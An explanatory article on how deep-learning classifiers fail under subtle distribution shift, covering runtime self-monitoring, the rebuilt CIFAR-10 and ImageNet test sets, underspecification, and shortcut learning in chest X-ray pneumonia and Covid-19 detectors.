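# Brittleness of deep learning under subtle distribution shift, and the case for self-monitoring models

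## What goes wrong when data drifts, and what a self-monitoring model is

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. It is a common cause of error in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that engineers tune on examples. A network that scores well in the laboratory can lose much of its accuracy after a small change of camera, hospital or season, and often nothing in its output shows the loss. Engineers call such systems brittle. Under the definition that *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) discusses, a brittle system works well within some bounds and poorly outside them.

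One proposed remedy is a self-monitoring model, which estimates whether its decisions are going wrong and acts on that estimate. It does this while running, without access to the right answers. It might withhold an answer, raise an alarm or pass the case to a person. The part that makes the estimate is called the monitor, and it may be inside the model or separate from it. How much and what kind of checking people must still do depends on how well the monitor works.

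### How a classifier learns, and what its test score promises

A classifier, such as an email filter, is a model that sorts inputs into categories. The filter's developers collect old messages that people have labeled "spam" or "wanted". A neural network converts each message into numbers, passes them through layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for each label. These probabilities are useless at first. A training procedure compares them with the true label, calculates how much each of the network's adjustable numbers contributed to the error, and changes each one slightly to reduce it. After many passes through the examples, the network classifies most of them correctly. Nobody gives the filter a definition of spam, so its rule is whatever combination of features happened to separate the two groups of examples.

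Since a network can memorise its examples, developers hold some messages back and measure accuracy on those. If the filter sorts 90% of 10,000 held-back messages correctly, its accuracy on further messages from the same source lies, with 95% confidence, within about 0.6 percentage points of that figure. This margin covers only random sampling error, so it is no guide to accuracy on messages from a different source, just as a poll of one city is no guide to opinion in another. Dietterich (2017) points out in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* that learning theory offers guarantees only when training and test data share a distribution. Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) report in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*, a Google Research article, that they rarely do in practice.

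The ways the match can fail have standard names. If X is the input and Y is the right answer, a source of data is a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives how often each input occurs with each answer. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts shifts by which part of this distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer for each input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Suppose a school adopts a spam filter trained on office mail. Its inputs now include messages about homework and football, but what counts as spam has not changed. The filter may still make mistakes because its training data had few such messages and because it may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

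Label shift is a change in how common each category is. P(Y) changes while P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs within each category, stays the same. For example, a wave of junk mail might raise the share of spam from one message in ten to one in two without changing what spam looks like. The filter learned the old proportions, so it tends to classify doubtful messages as wanted, even though many more of them are now spam.

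In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the correct label for the same input can change. For example, someone who has always thrown away holiday offers may start planning a holiday and want to receive them. The spam filter's old rule is then wrong even for messages identical to those in its training data.

Different kinds of shift often occur together, and some have nothing to do with the outside world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming service whose model predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, people might be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. The drop could also come from a faulty link between two database tables that has filled the listening counts with zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to cancel than before. The model's input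 data can look the same in both cases.

Even a small shift can lower accuracy. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, took a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93.7% accuracy and brightened the photographs in steps. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. At the mildest step, the network still got four in five photographs right, and it is hard to say whether those photographs should count as different from the training data at all. A subtle shift is a distribution shift like this one, which a person looking at the inputs would hardly notice or would think harmless. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* argues that performance generally falls gradually as inputs move away from the training data, in which case there may be no clear point at which anyone would declare the system broken.

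### Why the failure is silent

An ordinary program often stops with an error message when it meets an input it cannot handle, but a classifier assigns one of its labels to any input. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, ran into this problem with a system that identified stream insects from photographs so that biologists could judge the health of the water. He and his colleagues had trained it on 54 groups of insects, and it did well on its test set. But real stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species. Training had divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so the system had to assign each of these to one of the 54 groups.

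If the form of the output gives no warning, the direct way to discover a failure is to compare the model's answers with the correct ones, which often arrive late and sometimes never arrive. Leest and colleagues note that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and a loan default shows up months after the lending decision. A lender does not learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

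Models can also decline slowly, which makes the problem harder. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the rates at which patients developed the injury. A hospital that tracked only the ranking would have missed the decline.

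Engineers therefore monitor the inputs, which they can measure immediately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, describes the tradeoff between methods that track errors, which need the correct answers, and methods that track the data, which don't need them but may flag harmless shifts. Leest and colleagues describe a weak correlation between such input measures and actual loss of performance. A fault that erases a whole group of columns may barely affect performance, while a short delay in updating one other feature can seriously reduce it.

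They also tested whether software could estimate the loss without new labels. One standard method takes past customers whose outcomes are known, gives more weight to those who resemble current customers, and recalculates the model's F1 score, a performance measure that runs from 0 to 1. When customers' behaviour had really changed, the estimate was off by only 0.01. When a failed database link had caused the shift, it was off by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had happened. The faults were simulated, so the exact errors mean little outside the experiment, but the method's dependence on a correct guess about the cause will probably carry over.

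### Where the idea of self-monitoring comes from

The idea of a self-monitoring model comes partly from safety engineering, where a monitor is a simple component that checks whether a machine is about to break a stated safety rule and, if so, takes corrective action. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to whatever a laser detects. A related design, the "Simplex" architecture, switches between two controllers, one built for high performance and one for high assurance. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha.

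This arrangement is hard to apply to neural networks because nobody knows how to write a rule like "there is a pedestrian ahead" as a formula over pixels, which is why engineers use a network in the first place. Monitors for networks have therefore come to learn from data too. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what they look for: operating conditions outside those the designers specified, inputs unlike the training data, or signs in the model's internal state and outputs that it is failing. Guérin and colleagues argue that only actual errors matter, so a monitor should raise an alarm when the network misclassifies a familiar picture but not when it correctly classifies an unfamiliar one. An out-of-distribution score, which is meant to measure how unlike the training data a single input is, is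 therefore only a proxy for whether the network is wrong.

A monitor that learns from data may also have the weakness it is meant to detect. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) report a design principle from a French industrial research programme that a monitor should not share failure modes with the function it monitors. A monitor trained on the same examples as its model clearly risks breaking this principle.

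Self-monitoring networks go back at least to 1992, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University fitted one to a self-driving van. His paper *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes how the network learned to steer from a few minutes of human driving and to reconstruct the camera image from its own compressed internal summary. The summary had room only for features that were common in training, so the network reconstructed unusual roads poorly. On a quarter-mile stretch that went from a single lane to a two-lane street, the reconstruction error and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92. The van drove faster when the reconstruction was good.

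This is one of the field's clearest successes. Pomerleau explained that it worked because the network was small and narrowly trained, so it could not encode arbitrary scenes. Larger networks lack this limitation. Three decades later, Dietterich (2024) remarked in *AI in Open Worlds* that very few people can get the deep-learning version of the technique to work.

Dietterich had argued in his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2017, that any AI system must act on an incomplete model of the world and so needs some way to detect that its model is inadequate before taking a harmful action. He went further in a short essay, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), where he wanted AI systems to monitor their own behaviour continuously and to model their own expertise and that of their operators, so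 that they could send each problem to the right person.

Self-monitoring in a model resembles what psychologists call metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) traces the field through the work of John Flavell in the 1970s and of Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who separated "object-level" processes such as perception from the "meta-level" processes that assess them. People assess their own thinking with quick cues, such as a feeling that an answer is right. Artificial versions of these cues include a second model trained to predict the first one's errors, disagreement between several models doing the same task, and checks on whether an output is consistent with known constraints.

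Shakarian cautions that a cue that detects errors very accurately need not make the system more accurate, since knowing that an answer is wrong does not supply the right one. Alarms that are often wrong can still help. In one system that turned text into mathematical equations, only about 49% of the alarms pointed to real errors, yet the system as a whole reached 87.7% accuracy because an alarm led it to call on a stronger language model for a correction.

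### One doubtful decision, or a bad week

A monitor can flag a single decision as possibly wrong, or it can detect that a model's performance has worsened over many decisions. Engineers use "deterioration" to mean a fall in a deployed model's accuracy, not just a change in its inputs.

Dietterich considers doubting single decisions the harder task, since the monitor has only one input to go on. With a stream, it can compare the most recent batch of inputs with the batch before and test whether the two plausibly come from the same source. Detection lags behind the change, however, because the system keeps making decisions while the evidence builds up. Suppose an error rate climbs from 2% to 6%. Among 50 decisions whose right answers are known, the expected number of errors rises from one to three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among 1,000, it rises from 20 to 60, which is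 very unlikely to be due to chance.

The levels also guard against different dangers. Kaakai and Raffi observe that a single wrong answer seldom causes an accident in well-designed industrial systems, because engineers have already removed single points of failure. Persistent failure is more dangerous, since it leaves time for something else to go wrong. But an average over a stream can hide problems. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring practice, reports that failures often affect small groups of cases and do not show up in overall measures.

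A shortage of true labels limits monitoring at both levels. Stream monitors that use no labels can limit their false alarms only by making assumptions about the model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) starts from this problem and proposes adding a small number of true labels to correct the resulting bias.

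When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can abstain, which means giving no answer, or fall back to a safer action, as Pomerleau's van did by slowing down. It can also alert the engineers who maintain it or warn the people who rely on its output. Finally, it can ask a person to decide, which is called deferral. Deferral requires a rule for choosing which cases are worth a person's time.

None of these is safe everywhere. Ferreira and colleagues note that engineers often cannot build a simple backup controller for complex machines that depend on vision, because the backup would need vision too. The usual defaults are to hand control to a human driver, which is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and to brake hard, which is hazardous on a motorway.

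### The argument, and the premise it rests on

The case for self-monitoring rests on the claim that nobody can foresee every shift. Dietterich illustrates this with an old puzzle from AI research. To start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but there must also be no potato in the tailpipe, and the list of such conditions is endless. Testing a model before release can cover only the conditions somebody thought of.

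People cannot check every decision. Automated share trading, for example, moves too fast for anyone to inspect each trade. Even when there is time to check everything, inspectors can lose concentration. Kaakai and Raffi describe a Renault plant where an inspector examined every weld on a screen. Almost all the welds were good, which made the inspector's attention likely to slip. If shifts come without warning and people can check only a fraction of the decisions, the system itself must flag the ones that need checking.

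Both steps seem sound, but they show that a self-monitoring model would be useful, not that anyone can build one. The conclusion also requires that something available to the system while it runs can distinguish its wrong decisions from its right ones, even after the data have changed. Whether this holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one application to another.

The people who receive a warning must also be able to use it. As Dietterich's essay explains, staff using face recognition at a public event can check each alarm carefully, but an officer who is wearing a body camera and facing someone believed to be armed has no time to judge whether an alarm is false.

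### Measuring a monitor

Two rates measure how well a monitor works. Its detection rate is the share of wrong decisions that it flags or, for a stream, the share of periods of deterioration. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions, or of periods without deterioration, that it flags. Most monitors produce a score and flag whatever passes a threshold, so moving the threshold usually improves one rate and worsens the other. Researchers often fix the false alarm rate at 5% and compare detection rates.

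Catching more unfamiliar inputs can mean rejecting many familiar ones. For the insect classifier, Dietterich's group tried a rule that abstained when the model assigned a low probability to its own answer, a measure called confidence. At the setting that balanced the two kinds of mistake, the rule rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the unfamiliar objects. In another test, the group trained a detector on the letters A and B to reject all other letters. To miss fewer than 5% of the other letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

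Monitors work better when engineers can specify the problem in advance. At the Renault plant, monitors for blurred, dark or overexposed images caught 90% to 100% of them in an independent evaluation, although between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false. Blur and brightness are easy to define and measure, but a subtle shift is by definition one that nobody has anticipated.

The share of alarms that are false is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate. At 15 public events, face recognition used by South Wales Police found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich's essay gives this as a false alarm rate of 91.3%, but that is the share of alarms that were false. The rate as defined above would divide the false alarms by the number of people scanned who were not wanted, which is far larger, so the rate would be much lower. When errors are rare,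 even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms.

In an invented example, a model makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 2% are wrong. Its monitor catches 80% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct decisions. Then a subtle shift raises the error rate to 6%, and because the new errors look much like ordinary cases, the monitor now catches only half of them.

| Per day | Before the shift | After the shift |
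|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 600 |
| Wrong decisions flagged | 160 | 300 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 490 | 470 |
| Cases that people see | 650 | 770 |
| Errors that slip through | 40 | 300 |

The reviewers' workload rises by 18%, which might pass for a busy day. The errors that slip past them rise more than sevenfold.

The monitor's decline makes the problem harder to notice, because a weaker monitor misses more errors and sends reviewers fewer of the cases that would have revealed the shift. If it had still caught 80% of errors, it would have missed 120, and reviewers would have received 950 cases, an increase of 46% that someone would surely have asked about.

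The weakened monitor is still far better than chance. After the shift, reviewers who checked 770 decisions at random would find about 46 errors, compared with the 300 they find using the monitor. If they also checked a random 200 of the unflagged decisions each day, they would expect to find about one error a day before the shift and six or seven after it. A week of such counts would expose the monitor's failure, provided that a person can recognise a wrong decision by looking at it. That may be true of a weld, but with a loan the reviewers would have to wait for the outcome.

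## Image classifiers on rebuilt versions of their own test sets

Guérin and colleagues altered photographs to make their network fail. Networks also lose accuracy on unaltered photographs that differ from the original test images in little more than who collected them and when. The best-known evidence comes from a group of computer scientists, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, who rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections by following the original procedures. All 101 models in their final study scored lower on the new images.

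### How the group rebuilt the test sets

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) starts from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as airplane, cat and truck. Paid students had selected the images from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 keywords.

The group traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword. This mattered because the most common keyword for airplanes was "stealth bomber", so a new set full of passenger jets would have been a different test. One researcher took the students' role and chose about 9,000 unused pictures, following the original instruction sheet, and another rejected the doubtful ones. The group then sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images, keeping the original mix of keywords, and removed near-duplicates. They ran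 no classifier on the new set, now called CIFAR-10.1, until it was complete.

A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the same for ImageNet, a much larger collection whose standard version has 1,000 categories. They downloaded 208,145 candidate photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the source of nearly all the original test images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a given category, such as English foxhound. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is called its selection frequency.

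The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the group could estimate how often the same workers selected those. For each category, they then picked ten new pictures whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the originals. Finally, they looked through all 10,000 pictures in the new set, called ImageNetV2, and replaced bad ones themselves. At one point, about half of the pictures in the great white shark category showed statues or museum models.

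The final study tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet:

| Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (the weakest) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet (the best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
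| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

These models are now history. At the time, the loss on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress.

### The explanations they tested

The drop has three possible parts. If S is the old test set, D the source it came from, and S′ and D′ their new counterparts, then a model's accuracy A changes by

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

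The first bracket measures overfitting to the test set, which many researchers feared. For almost a decade, people had tried out designs on the same test images and kept whatever scored best, so the published scores might have reflected the quirks of those images. The second bracket is the effect of a real difference between the sources. The third is sampling error, which is at most about one point for 10,000 images.

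The ranking of models barely changed on the new test sets. Each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. In the most worrying kind of overfitting, the newest models would have had the most inflated scores, and progress on the old images would have partly vanished on the new ones. The results are good evidence against this, but as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, they do not rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score equally.

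Other possible causes explained little of the drop in accuracy. About 800 of the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 test images were near-copies of other images in the collection, which could explain at most one percentage point of the drop. Retuning one network's training settings raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to its training data barely improved its accuracy on the other half.

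The new images were not obviously harder for people. Nine graduate students labeled the images that were hardest for models in both versions of CIFAR-10, and their average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher on the new ones. The experiment was small, but its result fits the definition of a subtle shift.

The group also trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 images from new ones. The best was right 53.1% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. Although an ordinary network's accuracy fell eight points on the new images, the difference was almost undetectable one image at a time, at least for detectors trained on only 3,200 examples. An out-of-distribution score would have had very little signal to use. A monitor that pools many images might do better, and researchers have since used CIFAR-10.1 to test such monitors.

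### How many annotators chose the label

The remaining possible explanation was how people had selected the images. For ImageNet, the group built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. One contained only images that at least 70% of workers had ticked, and the other contained the ten most-ticked images in each category.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
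|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most-ticked images | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from the same website, and the researchers had checked their labels, yet accuracy varied by 14 points depending on how strictly the images were selected. That is about as large as the range of scores among all the networks that came after AlexNet, excluding a few small ones built to match AlexNet.

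This made the matched set puzzling, because its images looked slightly easier, if anything, than the originals, which had an average selection frequency of 71%. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the two sets were less closely matched than they appeared. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how many people would select a picture. Most raw Flickr candidates are poor examples of their category, so if eight of ten workers select one, that count probably overstates its quality. An original ImageNet picture has already passed a quality filter, so the same count is more likely to understate its quality. Matching pictures by their counts therefore tends to pair good originals with somewhat worse replacements.

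Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each. A few will land heads every time and look two-headed until someone flips them again. In their simplified formula, if n workers judge each picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set follows the ImageNet distribution and the rest follows the raw Flickr distribution. Here α and β describe the spread of quality in the Flickr pool. Taking α = β = 2 for illustration, ten workers per picture would leave 29% of the new set looking like unfiltered Flickr.

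To measure the real bias, they showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set, which had seemed two points easier, was more than four points harder. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The correction also slightly weakens the case against overfitting, because a point gained on the old images now corresponds to about one point on the new ones instead of 1.1, although progress still carries over in full.

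The reanalysis explains most of the ImageNet drop, but the networks still make more mistakes on pictures that are slightly less typical of their category. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that a separate experiment found people about equally accurate on both sets. Specialists who tried to match the two sets, and who measured the relevant quantity, still missed a difference worth about eight points. Few hospitals or factories will compare their data that carefully. The finding also does not apply to CIFAR-10, because the group did not match those images by workers' votes.

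### A straight line from old scores to new ones

Although every model lost accuracy, the losses were highly regular. With scores in percent, the relation was close to

new = 1.69 × old − 72.7 for CIFAR-10, and
new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 for ImageNet.

The ImageNet formula predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, as an illustration and not as the proven cause. Suppose that the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A model with skill s classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Averaging over all the images gives

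accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides puts accuracy on the probit scale, where it rises linearly with skill. This holds for both test sets, so a model's probit accuracy on one is a linear function of its probit accuracy on the other. If the new images are harder but equally varied, every model's accuracy falls by the same amount on this scale.

The CIFAR-10 results come close to this pattern. The three models in the table lost 2.9, 8.3 and 15.4 percentage points of accuracy, but on the probit scale they fell by 0.45, 0.47 and 0.50. By this measure, the best network was almost as sensitive to the shift as the worst, and it lost fewer percentage points mainly because it started with higher accuracy.

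In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found similar straight-line relationships between accuracy on the original test data and accuracy on satellite pictures from later years or wildlife camera pictures from new places. Making a network larger, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind only moved it along the line.

This regularity makes it possible to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as

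ρ = (accuracy after the shift) − (accuracy that the line predicts from its old score).

For example, the formula above predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet will score 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. A model that improves on both test sets only as the line predicts has an effective robustness of zero.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to make them robust. Hardly any of these techniques made a model more accurate under natural shifts than its accuracy on the original test set would predict. Robustness to artificial noise and blur correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2. Training a network to withstand specific distortions seems to give little protection against differences that engineers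 have not anticipated.

A high ρ is not enough by itself, either. In a test using neighboring video frames, some networks trained to resist deliberate attacks averaged 6.7 points above the line. But they were less accurate to begin with, and they still did worse than ordinary networks under the shift.

### Equal scores, different behavior

Miller and colleagues found an exception to this linear trend in Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals, in which a model must decide whether a small patch contains tumor. The test images came from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new one.

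D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data. One network might recognize tumors by the shape of the cells and another partly by the tint of the stain. If both rules work at the training hospitals, neither the training data nor the test score favors the better one, so which rule a network learns may depend on design details or on the random numbers with which training starts. Random variation between training runs does not fully explain the Camelyon17 results, because large differences remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model. Strong random alteration of the training images reduced the differences but did not remove them.

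*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when training data is noisy and contains features irrelevant to the right answer, models with higher test accuracy can do worse after a shift than models with lower test accuracy.

Underspecification is a bigger problem for someone choosing a model than a predictable drop in accuracy. If models that score higher on the original test set also score higher on the new one, the model with the best original score is still the best choice. But when the task is underspecified, several models can score equally well on the original test, and the person choosing needs labeled cases from the new setting to find out which of them will fail there.

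### Whether better models solve the problem

Better models help. The best CIFAR-10 network was more accurate on the new images than ResNet-110 had been on the old ones. But its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's nearly doubled. As models improve, the same shift lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points but multiplies the error rate by more. A team that planned its checking around the old error rate would therefore underestimate errors by a larger factor with the better model.

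Larger and more varied training data also helped, but unevenly. In Taori and colleagues' tests, this was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts. In the best case, it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network, trained on about 300 times as many images as ImageNet contains, scored slightly below the accuracy expected from its ImageNet result. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a set of sculptures, paintings and other renderings, where some models trained on extra data scored up to 29 points above the expected accuracy. Extra data probably helps most when it includes the kind of picture the model will later classify.

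Training on captioned pictures from the web further reduced the drop in accuracy on new test sets. OpenAI reported in 2021 that its model CLIP, trained on 400 million such pictures, matched an ordinary network's 76% accuracy on ImageNet and beat it by about six points on ImageNetV2, which cut the usual drop roughly in half. On ImageNet-R, CLIP's advantage was about 50 points.

Rapid progress on a hard test set can be misleading. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that among models more accurate than that network, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Later networks did not share all the weaknesses that the photographs had been chosen to expose. On test sets that were not selected this way, accuracy initially dropped less but improved more slowly.

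The evidence from 2026 does not settle how much of the problem remains. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still uses ImageNetV2 as a test of natural shift. But the set's photographs come from a public website and may be in the training data of models trained on the web, an overlap that Recht's group had taken great care to avoid. This makes the set less suited to those models than to their predecessors.

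Researchers have also tested vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) presents what it describes as the first tests of these models on naturally difficult images to cover classification, outlining objects and answering questions about pictures together. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that most benchmarks still resemble training data, with everyday photographs, short English captions and generic questions. It warns that models that do well on these benchmarks may do much worse on medical images, charts, screenshots or photographs taken in unusual light.

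## Pneumonia detectors that failed at other hospitals

Software could barely tell the rebuilt photograph collections from the originals. Chest X-rays from different hospitals also look alike to most people, but a network can almost always identify the hospital. A 2018 study showed how this ability can be mistaken for skill at diagnosis.

### Three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

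They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Ties count as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
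| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did worse at the other training hospital than at its own. Their drops in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Oddly, the network trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone.

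The extra performance came from comparing patients at different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its labels also counted cases in which the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Knowing the hospital was therefore enough to make a good guess about the label. Ranking patients by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

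A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the group divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

A network also distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colors, with air showing white. The researchers discovered this only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

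A network can encode such information without relying on it, as *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) points out. Zech's group tested reliance directly by assembling training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changing how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on pooled images and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance.

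### How training produces a shortcut

Training only reduces errors on the examples, so it reinforces any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the disease. When several features would work, the network usually learns the easiest one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, say this happens because the usual training procedure favors simple functions and because the usual measure of error puts little pressure on a network to keep learning once it has found a simple predictor. A metal token can be easier to learn than pneumonia because it is bright and always looks much the same, while pneumonia can be a faint haze.

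The held-out test images come from the same hospitals, so the token predicts the label there too, and the test score is high. The score drops sharply only on images where the token no longer predicts disease.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when position no longer predicted the shape. Shape and position both fit the training labels, so nothing in the training pictures could have shown that shape was the intended rule.

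Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays and hospital B supplies 3,000, and a classifier uses a hospital shortcut, basing its predictions only on the token in the corner of each image.

| | With pneumonia | Without | Score for every patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Hospital B | 30 | 2,970 | 1% |

There are 330 × 3,670 = 1,211,100 ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who does not. The classifier ranks a pair correctly if the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, which happens in 300 × 2,970 = 891,000 pairs. It ties when both are at the same hospital, in 299,100 pairs, and gets the remaining 21,000 wrong. So

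AUC = (891,000 + 299,100 / 2) / 1,211,100 ≈ 0.86.

Within either hospital, every patient has the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.5. The classifier therefore can't help a doctor at hospital A decide which patients to treat. If an outbreak then reversed the rates, to 1% at A and 30% at B, while the X-ray machines stayed the same, the pooled AUC would fall to 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

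### Covid-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The teams had typically taken positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a network could get every training example right just by recognizing the source.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 using 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and negative X-rays from the NIH collection. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did worse when tested on the first dataset, even though their positive and negative training images came from one region and were published by one research team.

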